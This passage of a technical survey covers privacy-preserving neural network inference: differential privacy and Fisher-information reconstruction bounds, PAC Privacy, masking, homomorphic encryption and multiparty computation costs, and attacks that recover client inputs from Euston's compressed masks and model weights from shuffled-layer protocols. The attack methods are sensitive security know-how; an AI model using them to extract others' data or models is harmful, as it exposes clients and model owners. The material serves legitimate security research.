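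Differential privacy usually protects statistics about many people, where a little noise can hide one person's contribution. When a client sends a single photo, the noise must hide the difference between any two photos, even between a melanoma and a harmless mole. With ten equally common classes, anyone who does not know the noise can classify photos with an accuracy of at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 9). A server therefore needs an ε of at least 4.4 to classify 90% of photos correctly, which would allow an attacker to win up to 98.8% of the rounds.

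A client who could subtract the noise from the result would avoid this limit, but an ordinary network's non-linear steps prevent that.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, measured the cost in an experiment on CIFAR-10. The client ran the first half of a ResNet-18 network, limited the length of the output, added Gaussian noise and sent the result to the server. They compared this with a method of their own that guarantees only a minimum reconstruction error. To put the two on the same scale, they converted the differential privacy guarantee into a minimum error as well:

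| Guaranteed squared error per pixel value | Accuracy with their method | Accuracy with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.09% | 64.64% |
| 0.0001 | 93.11% | 56.68% |
| 0.001 | 92.52% | 46.46% |
| 0.01 | 87.52% | 33% |

The comparison is unfair to differential privacy because the conversion ignores its limits on everything else an attacker could learn. The paper's formula for the noise gives the standard deviation where the standard result gives the variance, so the last column would be wrong if the experiments used the formula as printed. The guarantees in the table are also weak. Even the largest allows a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and a photo with that much error is still easy to recognize.

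### A lower bound on reconstruction error

Maeng and colleagues' method applies to an encoder of the form

*e* = *f*(*x*) + noise

where *x* has *d* numbers, *f* is a smooth function such as the first layers of a network, and the noise in each number is normally distributed with variance σ². The attacker knows *f* and σ but not the noise, and may have unlimited computing power. The Jacobian *J* is a matrix that contains the rate at which each number in *f*(*x*) changes with each number in *x*. An encoding reveals *x* more precisely if *J* is large compared with the noise.

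Let *s* be the gradient of log *p*(*e* | *x*) with respect to *x*, which measures how a small change in the photo would change the probability of the observed encoding. For normally distributed noise, *s* = *J*<sup>T</sup>(*e* − *f*(*x*))/σ². The Fisher information matrix is the average of *ss*<sup>T</sup>, which equals *J*<sup>T</sup>*J*/σ² because the noise *e* − *f*(*x*) has variance σ² in every direction.

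Now take an attacker whose reconstruction *x̂* is unbiased, meaning that it equals *x* when averaged over the noise. Differentiating this condition gives

E[(*x̂* − *x*) · *s*] = *d*

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the left side is at most E‖*x̂* − *x*‖² times E‖*s*‖², and E‖*s*‖² is the trace of the Fisher information matrix (the sum of its diagonal). Rearranging gives the bound:

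E‖*x̂* − *x*‖² / *d* ≥ *d*σ² / Tr(*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*)

The left side is the average squared error per number. The right side is the bound, 1/dFIL, where dFIL is what Maeng and colleagues call diagonal Fisher information leakage.

Suppose a photo has two pixels and the client sends their sum and difference, adding noise with σ = 0.2 to each. The rows of *J* are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so Tr(*J*<sup>T</sup>*J*) = 4, and the bound is 2 × 0.04 / 4 = 0.02. An attacker can achieve exactly this error by estimating the first pixel as half the sum of the two received numbers and the second as half their difference. The typical error is √0.02, or about 0.14 per pixel.

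### Attackers who know what photos look like

Real attackers are rarely unbiased, because they use what they know about photos in general. If the two pixels vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 0.2, an attacker can ignore the encoding and guess the average, with a squared error of 0.04. If the client added enough noise, the bound above would exceed 0.04, and this attacker's error would be lower than the bound.

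The van Trees inequality, which dates from the 1960s, corrects this. It applies the same argument to *s* plus the gradient of log π(*x*), where π is the probability distribution of photos. With this addition, the equation for E[(*x̂* − *x*) · *s*] holds on average for every attacker, biased or not. The result is

average squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + *P*)

where *P* measures how much the attacker knows in advance. For normally distributed pixels, *P* is 1 divided by their variance, which is 25 in the example. The bound falls from 0.02 to 1/(50 + 25) = 0.013. With unlimited noise, it approaches 0.04, the error of guessing the average.

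Maeng and colleagues tested both bounds on artificial data of this kind, with 784 numbers per input. An attack that used the known distribution broke the bound for unbiased attackers, but neither of their attacks broke the new bound.

There is no formula for π for real photos, so *P* has to be estimated with a neural network. The estimate was unreliable for ordinary images, so Maeng and colleagues first blurred the distribution by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each pixel. When they used a standard deviation of only 0.01, one attack achieved a lower error than the estimated lower bound. The inequality is proved, but a bound calculated from it can be wrong if the estimate of *P* is inaccurate.

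The added noise also makes the bound less informative, because the bound now applies to the noisy photo rather than the clean one the client wanted to hide. An attacker who knew the clean photo exactly would still have a squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625 on the noisy one, so a bound near 0.06 does not rule out an almost perfect copy of the clean photo.

The method preserved accuracy best when the client ran more of the network. These are the results for ResNet-18, which reached 92.70% on CIFAR-10 and 72.13% on CIFAR-100 without protection:

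| Client's part ends after | CIFAR-10, 1/dFIL = 10 | CIFAR-10, 1/dFIL = 100 | CIFAR-100, 1/dFIL = 10 | CIFAR-100, 1/dFIL = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 74.44% | 57.97% | 44.10% | 30.69% |
| Block 4 | 91.35% | 84.27% | 59.51% | 41.29% |
| Block 6 | 92.35% | 87.58% | 65.77% | 39.18% |

These figures required a network specially trained to tolerate the noise and compress the client's output. Without this training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 22.11% with a split after block 4 and 1/dFIL = 10. A late split also defeats much of the purpose of renting a server. ResNet-18 has eight blocks that require similar amounts of computation, so a client that runs six of them does about three quarters of the work, compared with about a third for CSPS.

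A value of 10 for 1/dFIL means that the encoding adds little to what the attacker already knows about individual pixels. It does not mean that real attackers have a squared error of 10. If pixels run from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. Pixels in this range vary so little that *P* is at least about 3, so a dFIL of 0.1 lowers the bound by at most about 3%.

Yet the same encoding lets the server classify a photo correctly 91% or 92% of the time. A guarantee about average pixel error provides almost no assurance that the class is hidden, and in this design the server computes the answer itself. The guarantee is also an average over photos, so an unusual photo may be much easier to reconstruct. Maeng and colleagues suggest computing dFIL for each photo to find such photos before sending them.

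A CSPS client could obtain this kind of guarantee by adding noise to its encodings. HRR binding preserves lengths, so *J*<sup>T</sup>*J* is the identity matrix and the bound for unbiased attackers is σ², even if the attacker knows the secret. But sending the noisy photo without binding it gives the same bound, so the secret does not improve this guarantee.

### Tighter bounds

Dividing by the trace treats all directions alike, which wastes information if the encoder hides some features of a photo much better than others. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replace the old bound with

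average squared error ≥ (1/*d*) Tr[(*F* + *S*)<sup>−1</sup>]

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix averaged over photos, and *S* is the matrix of prior knowledge, whose average diagonal entry is *P*. Suppose that *F* + *S* is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The old bound is 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02, while the new one is the average of 1/100 and 1/1, or about 0.5. The two agree if the encoder preserves every direction equally well.

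The new approach also gives a bound for encoders without noise if they discard the same directions for every photo. If the client in the two-pixel example sends only the exact sum, the attacker never learns the difference between the pixels. If each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is 0.02 for any attack.

This method gives no guarantee for CSPS. HRR binding hides a photo's Fourier angles, but the small changes that affect only the angles differ from photo to photo. When the method averages over many photos, no direction remains completely hidden, so the bound is zero. The photo may still be hard to recover, but this method cannot prove that it is.

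Hwang and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a linear encoder and normally distributed data, the best possible attack matched the bound exactly. For deeper networks with trained weights, their attacks did much worse than the bound allowed, and the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attacks were weak. They also derived the first working bound for LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that compares features from a trained network and agrees better with human judgment than pixel error does. No attack violated this bound, but it was often too loose to be informative.

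Their bound for encoders without noise depends on a threshold that the theorem does not justify. In practice, few directions have exactly zero information, so they treated a direction as hidden if its value was below 0.0001 times the largest. Attacks broke the bound when the threshold was 0.01, and with a threshold of zero the bound always held but was very loose. Without noise, an attacker can in principle amplify even a very weak signal, so the only support for 0.0001 is that attacks failed to break the bound at that threshold.

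They found that MNIST digits are almost impossible to protect from reconstruction if the server can identify the digit. The average of all the training images of a 7 closely resembles most individual 7s, so an attacker who knows only the label can produce a recognizable copy. This would not work for cat photos, because their average does not resemble any particular cat. They conclude that a paper claiming both high accuracy and full protection on MNIST probably used a weak attack. This applies to the failed reconstruction attacks on CSPS, since Alam and colleagues' trained attacker identified 81% of MNIST digits from their encodings and could have produced a plausible copy of each from the average image for its class.

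### PAC Privacy

Another approach limits how often an attacker succeeds at a chosen task. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2022) call their version "probably approximately correct" privacy, after a theory of machine learning. The defender first decides what counts as a successful attack, such as reconstructing a photo to within a given error or naming the diagnosis. An encoder has PAC Privacy with parameter δ if no attacker can succeed with probability 1 − δ or more. The attacker is assumed to know the encoder and the distribution of photos, and to have unlimited computing power.

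They illustrate the difference from the distinguishing game with a client that publishes the average of many random numbers. In that game, an attacker choosing between two known lists with different averages always picks the right one. But an attacker who knows only how the client generated the numbers cannot recover the list from its average.

The guarantee compares the attacker's best success rate before seeing the encoding, *q*, with the best rate afterwards, *p*. The link is the mutual information *I* between photo and encoding, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

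*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *I*

If *I* is 0.02, an attacker who could guess a yes-or-no fact correctly 50% of the time before seeing the encoding can guess it correctly at most about 60% of the time afterward. A success rate of 10% can rise to at most 16.5%, and one of 1% to at most 3.6%.

The defender can choose the noise without analyzing the encoder, which is a major advantage over differential privacy. A differential privacy proof usually needs the largest possible difference between the outputs for any two inputs, and finding this for a neural network is generally infeasible. For PAC Privacy, the procedure is roughly as follows:

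1. Draw many sample photos from the same distribution as the client's.
2. Run the encoder on each and measure how much the outputs vary in each direction.
3. Choose Gaussian noise, with more in the directions that vary more, so that an upper bound on *I* stays below the target with high confidence.
4. Encode the real photo, add the noise and send the result.

For a single-number output with variance *v* and noise of variance *t*, the upper bound is ½ ln(1 + *v*/*t*). Keeping *I* at 0.02 requires noise with about five times the output's standard deviation. If the encoding has 3,072 independent numbers that vary equally, the noise added to each must have about 280 times that number's standard deviation. Xiao and Devadas point out that noise need not grow with the number of outputs if most of them hardly vary from one input to the next, as in many statistical calculations. But an encoding of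 a single photo usually has to vary a good deal to be useful.

The inequality also limits how private a useful encoding can be. If a server uses the encoding to classify inputs into ten equally common classes with 90% accuracy, its success rate has risen from 10% to 90%, so *I* must be at least 1.76. At that value, the bound on an attacker's chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact is 100%, so the inequality guarantees no protection. It can still guarantee some protection for secrets that are harder to guess. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing which photo the client sent, the bound on that chance after the attacker sees the encoding would be about 16%.

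Encoding the same photo repeatedly weakens the guarantee, because the information from independently noisy encodings can add up. Ten encodings with *I* = 0.02 each could reveal up to 0.2 in total, which raises the limit on guessing the yes-or-no fact correctly from 60% to about 80%.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed distribution. If the sample photos come from one hospital whose patients differ from the client's, the calculated noise may be too small. If the server knows from the client's account that a patient has already had a melanoma, its chance of success before seeing the encoding is higher than the one used in the calculation. Like the bound on reconstruction error, the guarantee holds only on average over photos.

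Later work mainly reduces the noise or the computation needed to calculate it. Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) found a more efficient way to choose noise that differs by direction, and applied it to standard algorithms such as k-means and random forests. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (2025) shows that the usual procedure adds more noise than necessary when the outputs are not normally distributed, because its upper bound on *I* is too high. The paper's replacement procedure estimates *I* more closely, and outperformed both the usual procedure and differential privacy in the paper's experiments.

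Xiao and colleagues applied PAC Privacy to the kind of obfuscation that earlier designers had defended only by showing that attacks failed. They take familiar operations (multiplying data by a secret matrix, mixing several samples and shuffling) and add noise to the result. They can then prove limits on how well an attacker can reconstruct the data or tell whether a particular person's data was included. They report a much better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than earlier ways of calculating the guarantee gave. However, according to Hwang and colleagues, nobody has compared these PAC Privacy bounds with the results of realistic attacks, so it is unclear how close the bounds are to the true risk.

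In CSPS, the server receives the exact Fourier magnitudes, so CSPS too would need added noise for a useful guarantee of this kind. The noise would lower the client's accuracy further.

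## Cryptographic protocols and the shortcuts that weaken them

Noise added to an encoding reduces accuracy because it stays in the answer. A client that can remove the noise afterwards can add enough to hide the input completely and still get the right result. Cryptographic protocols do this for whole neural networks, but they are slow. Several designs save time by replacing part of a protocol with a faster step that has no security proof, and in 2026 researchers broke three of these shortcuts.

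### Masks that cancel

Suppose that a client has the input 5 and the server's layer multiplies by the weight 3. Both sides calculate modulo 17, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. The client can hide the input as follows:

1. In advance, it picks a random mask from 0 to 16, say 14, and computes 3 × 14 = 42, which leaves 8.
2. It adds the mask to the input and sends the result, 5 + 14 = 19, which leaves 2.
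3. The server multiplies by the weight and returns 3 × 2 = 6.
4. The client subtracts 8 from 6 and gets −2, which is 15 modulo 17. This is the correct answer, 3 × 5.

The server receives only the number 2, which could be 5 with mask 14, 0 with mask 2, or 16 with mask 3. This is a one-time pad that uses addition instead of XOR, so the server learns nothing about the client's number as long as the client picks each mask uniformly and uses it only once.

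The method fails at a non-linear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the remainders 9 to 16 stand for −8 to −1. ReLU should leave the input 5 unchanged. The mask 14, which stands for −3, turns this input into 2, and the server applies ReLU and returns 2. The client's precomputed value is ReLU of −3, which is 0, so subtracting it gives 2 instead of 5. The client cannot precompute the right correction, because it depends on the input as well as the mask.

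Neural networks normally use real numbers, and masking those directly loses perfect secrecy because no distribution makes all real numbers equally likely. Suppose the input is either 0 or 5 and the client adds a normally distributed mask with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker who guesses "5" whenever the sum exceeds 2.5 is right about 60% of the time. A wider mask brings this closer to 50% but never reaches it, and it uses up the computer's limited precision. If the client instead adds a uniformly random mask modulo 17, sums wrap around and every remainder is equally likely, whatever the input. *EncFormer* (2026), a protocol for language models, draws its masks uniformly from a finite set of this kind, which makes the masked value independent of the data.

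*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses masks modulo *p* to run full-size image networks. The server has a trusted chip and a faster graphics processor (GPU) that the client does not trust. For each linear layer, the trusted chip masks the data, sends it to the GPU and removes the mask from the result. The chip computes the non-linear steps itself, but these make up only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, a large image network. To get whole numbers, Slalom multiplies each value by 256 and rounds it. It sets *p* to 2<sup>24</sup> − 3, which is larger than any value that occurs in the networks. Rounding reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

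Slalom also checks the GPU's results. For a layer with input *x* and weights *W*, the trusted chip keeps a secret random vector *s* and the precomputed product *Ws*. When the GPU returns *y* as the value of *xW*, the chip tests whether *y* · *s* = *x* · *Ws*. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong result almost never passes.

With both masking and checking, Slalom ran 4 to 11 times faster than the trusted chip alone, not counting preparation. Applying a layer to a mask takes as much work as applying it to a photo, so masking moves the work to quiet periods without reducing it. Slalom also exchanges more than 50 megabytes per VGG16 prediction because data goes back and forth at every layer. This is acceptable between two chips in one machine, but Tramèr and Boneh consider it prohibitive over a longer distance.

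Their proof of privacy assumes that the trusted chip does not leak its secrets and that its pseudorandom number generator is secure. The proof would not cover the systems described earlier that save preparation time by building every mask from a small fixed set of vectors. GELO, which divides the work in a similar way, avoids the preparation but has no proof of privacy.

### Homomorphic encryption

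With homomorphic encryption, the client does not have to prepare a result for each mask. The server can update the encrypted data so that the client's key still removes the mask at the end. In the toy version below, the client calculates modulo 1,000 with the secret key 17. For each message, it picks a random number *a*, adds the mask 17*a* and a little noise to the message, and sends the total together with *a*:

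| | Message | *a* | Mask 17*a* | Noise | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 200 | 51 | 867 | 3 | 51 and 70 |
| Second number | 300 | 80 | 360 | −2 | 80 and 658 |
| Sum | 500 | 131 | 227 | 1 | 131 and 728 |

The server produces the last row by adding the numbers it received, without knowing the messages or the key. The client computes the new mask from 131, subtracts it from 728 to get 501, and rounds to 500.

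An attacker could try all 1,000 keys here, but real schemes use keys with a thousand or more numbers. Noise is added because anyone who knew enough of the messages could otherwise find the key by ordinary algebra. Security then depends on the assumption that no feasible computer can tell the masked values from random ones. Cryptographers call this task the learning with errors problem and have studied it for about two decades.

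The server can also multiply encrypted numbers, but this makes the noise grow faster. Before the noise corrupts the message, the server has to refresh the encrypted data with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping. *NPUFHE* (2026), a system that runs homomorphic encryption on an AI chip, bootstraps 19 times to classify one small photo. Most systems for neural networks use the CKKS scheme, which packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext (a block of encrypted data) and gives approximate results. CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace ReLU and other non-linear functions with polynomials or with procedures that repeat simple steps.

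The protection covers the input, every intermediate value and the answer. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume for their system that the server follows the protocol, and they treat the model's weights, the prompt's length and the running time as public. They do not consider a server that returns wrong results or an attacker who exploits side channels such as power consumption.

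### Secure multiparty computation

In secure multiparty computation, the parties split every number into random shares that add up to it. In the first example, the server's share of the input is the masked value 2 and the client's share is 3, which is −14 modulo 17. Each share is uniformly random by itself. If both parties know that the weight is 3, each can multiply its share by 3, and the results, 6 and 9, add up to 15. When the weights are private, or when the parties need to know whether a shared number is negative, they have to exchange further masked messages.

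These exchanges make non-linear layers slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* that a linear layer typically takes two rounds of communication, while a non-linear layer takes dozens. They cite studies in which non-linear layers account for 75% to 90% of the total time. EncFormer needs only seven rounds for the non-linear steps in each layer of a language model, because it replaces some of the functions with simpler ones and retrains the model to fit.

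Multiparty computation can hide the client's input from the server and the server's weights from the client, except for what the answer reveals about the weights. The usual proofs assume that both sides follow the protocol and try to learn secrets only from the messages they receive. Versions that divide the data among several servers also assume that the servers do not pool their shares.

A protocol that keeps data confidential does not stop a dishonest client from doing harm without learning any secret. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) describes a client that makes small changes to a photo until the network misclassifies it, for instance to pass a face-recognition check. The paper's attack on private inference protocols needed three to eight times fewer queries than earlier attacks on unprotected networks.

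### What the protocols cost

*FHEON* (2025) uses homomorphic encryption to process small photos on an ordinary processor, and *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) processes a large batch of them together to reduce the computation per photo. *Jaguar* (2026) is a two-party protocol for larger photos.

*MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs BERT-base, a language model often used to classify text, under homomorphic encryption, while Fan and colleagues run the much larger Llama-3-8B. Both systems process a whole prompt at once. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addresses the slower task of generating an answer, which a model does one token at a time.

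| Task | Method | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photo, ResNet-20 | Homomorphic, ordinary processor | 403 s | *FHEON* |
| Small photo, ResNet-20 | Homomorphic, AI chip | 9.9 s | *NPUFHE* |
| Small photo, ResNet-20 | Homomorphic, batch of 256 | 8.4 s per photo | *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* |
| Larger photo, ResNet-50 | Two-party, local network | 25.6 s | *Jaguar* |
| 128-token text, BERT-base | Homomorphic, one GPU | 2.4 min on average | Zhang and colleagues |
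| 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B | Homomorphic, one GPU | 6.1 min | Fan and colleagues |
| One token of an answer, Llama-3-8B | Homomorphic, one GPU | 5.2 min | Yu and colleagues |

The systems ran on different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of their relative speed. Yu and colleagues estimated their figure by adding up the times for separate parts of the model. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours.

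Encryption reduces accuracy much less than CSPS does. With the AI chip, ResNet-20 classified 92.21% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly under encryption and 92.41% without it, whereas CSPS lost about 5 percentage points on the same dataset. There is less evidence for Llama-3-8B. Fan and colleagues found that replacing the model's non-linear functions with polynomials made little difference to how well it predicts text, but they ran that test without encryption. Under encryption, they report only three runs on one prompt, all of which gave the expected next token.

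The protocols also send a lot of data. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports an average of about 1,340 megabytes per party for one VGG16 prediction, down from about 3,170 with an earlier multiparty protocol. Homomorphic encryption needs only one exchange, but each ciphertext is large. A CKKS ciphertext takes up 16*NL* bytes, where *N* is the number of coefficients in each of its polynomials and *L* is the number of moduli. *L* grows with the number of multiplications the ciphertext must support. With *N* = 65,536 and *L* = 16, a ciphertext takes up about 17 megabytes, compared with 3 kilobytes for a small color photo.

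In 2022, Alam and colleagues wrote that every cryptographic method was slower than "simply running the computation locally". This is still true by a wide margin for the image networks in the table. *Beyond Latency* (2026), which compares the two kinds of protocol, gives about 40 million operations per prediction for ResNet-20 and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. Even a slow processor running 10 billion operations per second would need about 4 milliseconds for the first network and 0.4 seconds for the second. The encrypted prediction on the AI chip therefore takes about 2,500 times as long as the local one, and the two-party prediction about 60 times as long. Faster connections would not close the gap completely, since *Federated Inference* (2026) found multiparty computation much slower than ordinary inference even with no network between the parties.

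The margin is smaller for language models. Llama-3-8B needs roughly 2 trillion operations to read 128 tokens, which would take about 200 seconds on the same slow processor. Under encryption, the same task takes 366 seconds on a powerful GPU. But the model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, more than many phones can hold in memory, so some clients could not run it locally.

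Homomorphic inference now works on language models with 8 billion parameters, though in 2022 Alam and colleagues knew of none on anything larger than CIFAR-10. *PUMA* (2023) reported running LLaMA-7B, a model of similar size, in five minutes with multiparty computation.

The 2022 claim is about speed, not the client's workload. With homomorphic encryption, the client only encrypts the input and decrypts the answer, so it may do less work than if it ran the network itself, although someone still has to pay for several minutes of GPU time per prompt.

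### Euston's compressed masks

Euston, a 2026 protocol for language models, combines masks with homomorphic encryption. The client arranges its input in a matrix *A* with *m* rows and *n* columns, subtracts a random matrix *R* and sends *A* − *R* to the server, which owns the model. The server also needs *R* in encrypted form so that it can add the mask back under encryption. Encrypting all *m* × *n* numbers in *R* would be expensive, so Euston's designers split the mask into three factors:

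*R* = *UDH*

*D* is a diagonal matrix with only *m* diagonal entries, and *U* and *H* are matrices that act roughly like rotations. The client encrypts *D* and sends *U* and *H* unencrypted. This reduces the data sent by a factor of about 2.8.

*Breaking Euston* shows that *U* and *H* give away almost everything. The simplest case is the one in which they do not rotate anything, so that the mask is itself diagonal:

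| Input *A* | Mask *R* | Sent to server, *A* − *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4 | 40, 0, 0 | −37, 1, 4 |
| 2, 5, 6 | 0, 7, 0 | 2, −2, 6 |

The mask hides two of the six numbers and leaves the other four readable. In a real run, the rotations spread the mask over the whole matrix, but the server knows *U* and *H* and can undo them. It computes

*U*<sup>T</sup>(*A* − *R*)*H*<sup>T</sup> = *U*<sup>T</sup>*AH*<sup>T</sup> − *D*

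and only the diagonal of this matrix contains any trace of the mask. The attack sets the diagonal to zero and rotates the result back, keeping the parts of the input that the mask never touched. For 128 tokens with 768 numbers each, the unknown part amounts to 128 numbers out of 98,304.

The average error, relative to the size of the input, is at most 1/√*n*. For BERT-base (*n* = 768), the formula gives 0.036, and the measured errors were between 0.035 and 0.037. For CIFAR-100 photos, the measured errors were about 0.18, or 1/√32. Larger masks do not help, because a larger *D* only changes numbers that the attack discards.

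The attack exposes the client's input to the model's owner, which the protocol should prevent. It works because the client encrypted only a small part of the mask and revealed the rest. The attack does not break the encryption, and the server never learns *D*. Encrypting the whole mask would stop this attack but give up Euston's bandwidth savings, and perfect secrecy would still require uniform masks instead of real-valued ones.

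ArrowCloak, a scheme meant to protect a model's owner by hiding the model's weights, failed in a similar way. It adds a mask to each column of a weight matrix, but all the masks point in the same direction. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), an attacker can estimate this direction from the masked weights, remove it, and then undo the scheme's reordering of the columns.

### Shuffled layers

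Non-linear layers take most of the running time, so some protocols let the client compute them without encryption. The server runs each linear layer on protected data, and the client reads the output, applies the non-linear function and sends the result back in protected form. Li and colleagues report that this makes language model inference tens of times faster.

It does not reveal the client's data to the server, but it shows the client what goes into and comes out of every linear layer. With enough examples, the client can solve for the weights. Designers have tried to prevent this by shuffling the outputs into a new random order each time. (The skin clinic would not need this protection, because it owns its model. A company that sells predictions would.)

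Shuffling a layer's outputs can still reveal its weights. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with weights 4, −1 and 7 for the first input and 2, 5 and 0 for the second. A client that sends (1, 0) gets 4, −1 and 7 in some order. If it also sends (0, 1), it gets 2, 5 and 0 in some order. It then knows all six weights, but not which of the first three feeds the same output as which of the second three.

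Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, prove that *d* + 1 queries to a layer with *d* inputs are enough to exactly recover a summary of the layer that does not depend on the order of its outputs. They attacked a ResNet-20 protected by homomorphic encryption, noise and shuffling, and recovered the summaries of all its linear layers without error in 5,712 queries. The summaries identify the model, can show which other model it came from, and make other methods of copying it more effective, but they do not reveal the full weights.

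The designers of such schemes had justified them with a form of differential privacy in which shuffling strengthens the protection that noise gives. Kim and Lee show that this argument does not apply. It requires enough noise to blur each value, but the client needs correct results for the rest of the calculation, so the noise must stay below the level the argument requires.

The attack by Li and colleagues recovers approximate weights of language models. The designers of these protocols had relied on there being too many possible orders to search, at least 10<sup>157</sup> for a list of 100 values. The attack avoids this search by having the client send the same prompt many times, so the server returns almost the same values in different orders. If one reply contains 0.91, −0.30 and 0.42 and the next contains 0.43, 0.90 and −0.31, the corresponding values are easy to identify. A standard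 matching algorithm does this for lists of up to 3,072 values, with fewer than 2% mismatched.

The protocols round numbers after each multiplication, which introduces a small random error, by default about 2<sup>−18</sup>. Identical replies would add no new information about the weights, but these errors make each reply slightly different, which gives the client enough independent equations to solve for them. The client recovers the rows and columns in an unknown order, but the model computes the same function as long as the order is consistent from one layer to the next.

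Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, with about 33,000 and 49,000 queries. They estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar for either model at commercial prices. The copies were worse than the originals at first, but up to six minutes of further training nearly closed the gap. In the results below, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

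| Version | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy as first recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The attack exposes the owner's model but reveals nothing about other clients' prompts. The attacking client follows the protocol and only chooses which prompts to send, so the usual assumption that both sides follow the rules offers no protection. Recovery becomes less accurate as models grow, and Li and colleagues did not test the attack on models as large as those companies now sell.

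## Inconsistent results and the wording of security claims

The shortcuts in cryptographic protocols failed because attackers found cases that the designers' arguments did not cover. For CSPS, the designers' own test results are inconsistent. In 2024, Alam and colleagues repeated their clustering test with several new bindings. Their preferred binding, HLB, scored close to zero on four datasets. On the fifth, MNIST, clustering the server's outputs partly sorted the images by digit, but they still concluded that HLB improved security.

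### The 2024 leakage test

The test was the same as in 2022, except that Alam and colleagues left out spectral clustering. These are the highest ARI scores that any of the four remaining algorithms reached, in percent:

| Data and binding | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, HRR | 1.51 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Outputs, VTB | 8.63 | 0.14 | 1.63 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
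| Outputs, MAP | 42.43 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Outputs, HLB | 18.44 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Encodings, HRR | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Encodings, VTB | 4.67 | 1.37 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Encodings, MAP | 3.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Encodings, HLB | 2.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The HRR scores are identical to those from 2022. The paper gives separate accuracies for MAP-B and MAP-C but only one set of leakage scores for "MAP", without specifying which version.

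A score of 42.43% indicates a serious leak. If the ten clusters are about equal in size, two images from the same cluster show the same digit about 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The figure is about 27% for HLB and 11% for HRR. A server could learn which digit each cluster mostly contains by encoding some digits of its own and running them through the U-Net.

The scores depend heavily on the clustering algorithm. On MAP's MNIST outputs, GMM scored 42.43%, k-means 15.91%, Birch 7.09% and HDBSCAN 0.48%. HLB's scores ranged from 7.60% to 18.44%, with Birch the highest. MAP therefore appears to hide digits better than HLB if tested only with Birch, but worse if tested only with GMM.

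### How the paper explains MNIST

Alam and colleagues make an exception for MNIST because it is "routinely degenerate", but they do not explain the phrase. In 2022, they used "degenerate" for HDBSCAN runs that treated almost every image as an outlier. Such runs score zero, so that meaning cannot explain a high score. They may mean that MNIST is too easy to be informative, which is a fair complaint about accuracy because every binding gets at least 98.4% of the digits right. But easy data is useful in a leakage test because a weak attack is more likely to find a leak there. In 2022, they themselves used MNIST's score of about 1.5% as evidence that CSPS leaks little even in the worst case.

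They also call the MNIST result a reminder that the security of CSPS is "heuristic, not guaranteed". That is true, but it would be true even if every score had been zero. The description does not convey that the attack on MNIST worked without using labels or secrets.

The HLB paper concludes that HLB offers "improved accuracy with simultaneously improved security". HLB is more accurate than HRR on all five datasets. However, the paper requires an ARI near zero on both encodings and outputs for the defence to succeed, and HLB does not meet this requirement on MNIST, where its highest output score is 12 times that of HRR.

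On the outputs of the other four datasets, HLB does score lower than HRR. Randomly sorting 10,000 images into equally large clusters would typically give an ARI about 0.014 percentage points from zero. HLB's scores of 0.01% and 0.02% are therefore consistent with chance, while HRR's 0.21% on CIFAR-10 is not. So clustering found slight information about the classes in HRR's outputs and none in HLB's.

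The clustering results are weak evidence that HLB is more secure, because clustering missed most of the class information that a trained attacker found in HRR encodings. The 2024 paper reports no tests with a trained attacker for any of the new bindings. HLB encodings of CIFAR-10 images score 0.00% on clustering, even though each contains almost the whole photo if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A low output score can also mean that the network has failed to learn. VTB's output scores on SVHN are at most 0.14%, but its accuracy there suggests that the network gives the same answer for every image, in which case its outputs reveal nothing about the class.

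### Possible causes

Part of the explanation may be that MNIST is unusual. Its images are mostly black, with simple, centred digits, so images of the same digit look alike. This cannot be the whole explanation, because HRR scored only 1.51% on the same images.

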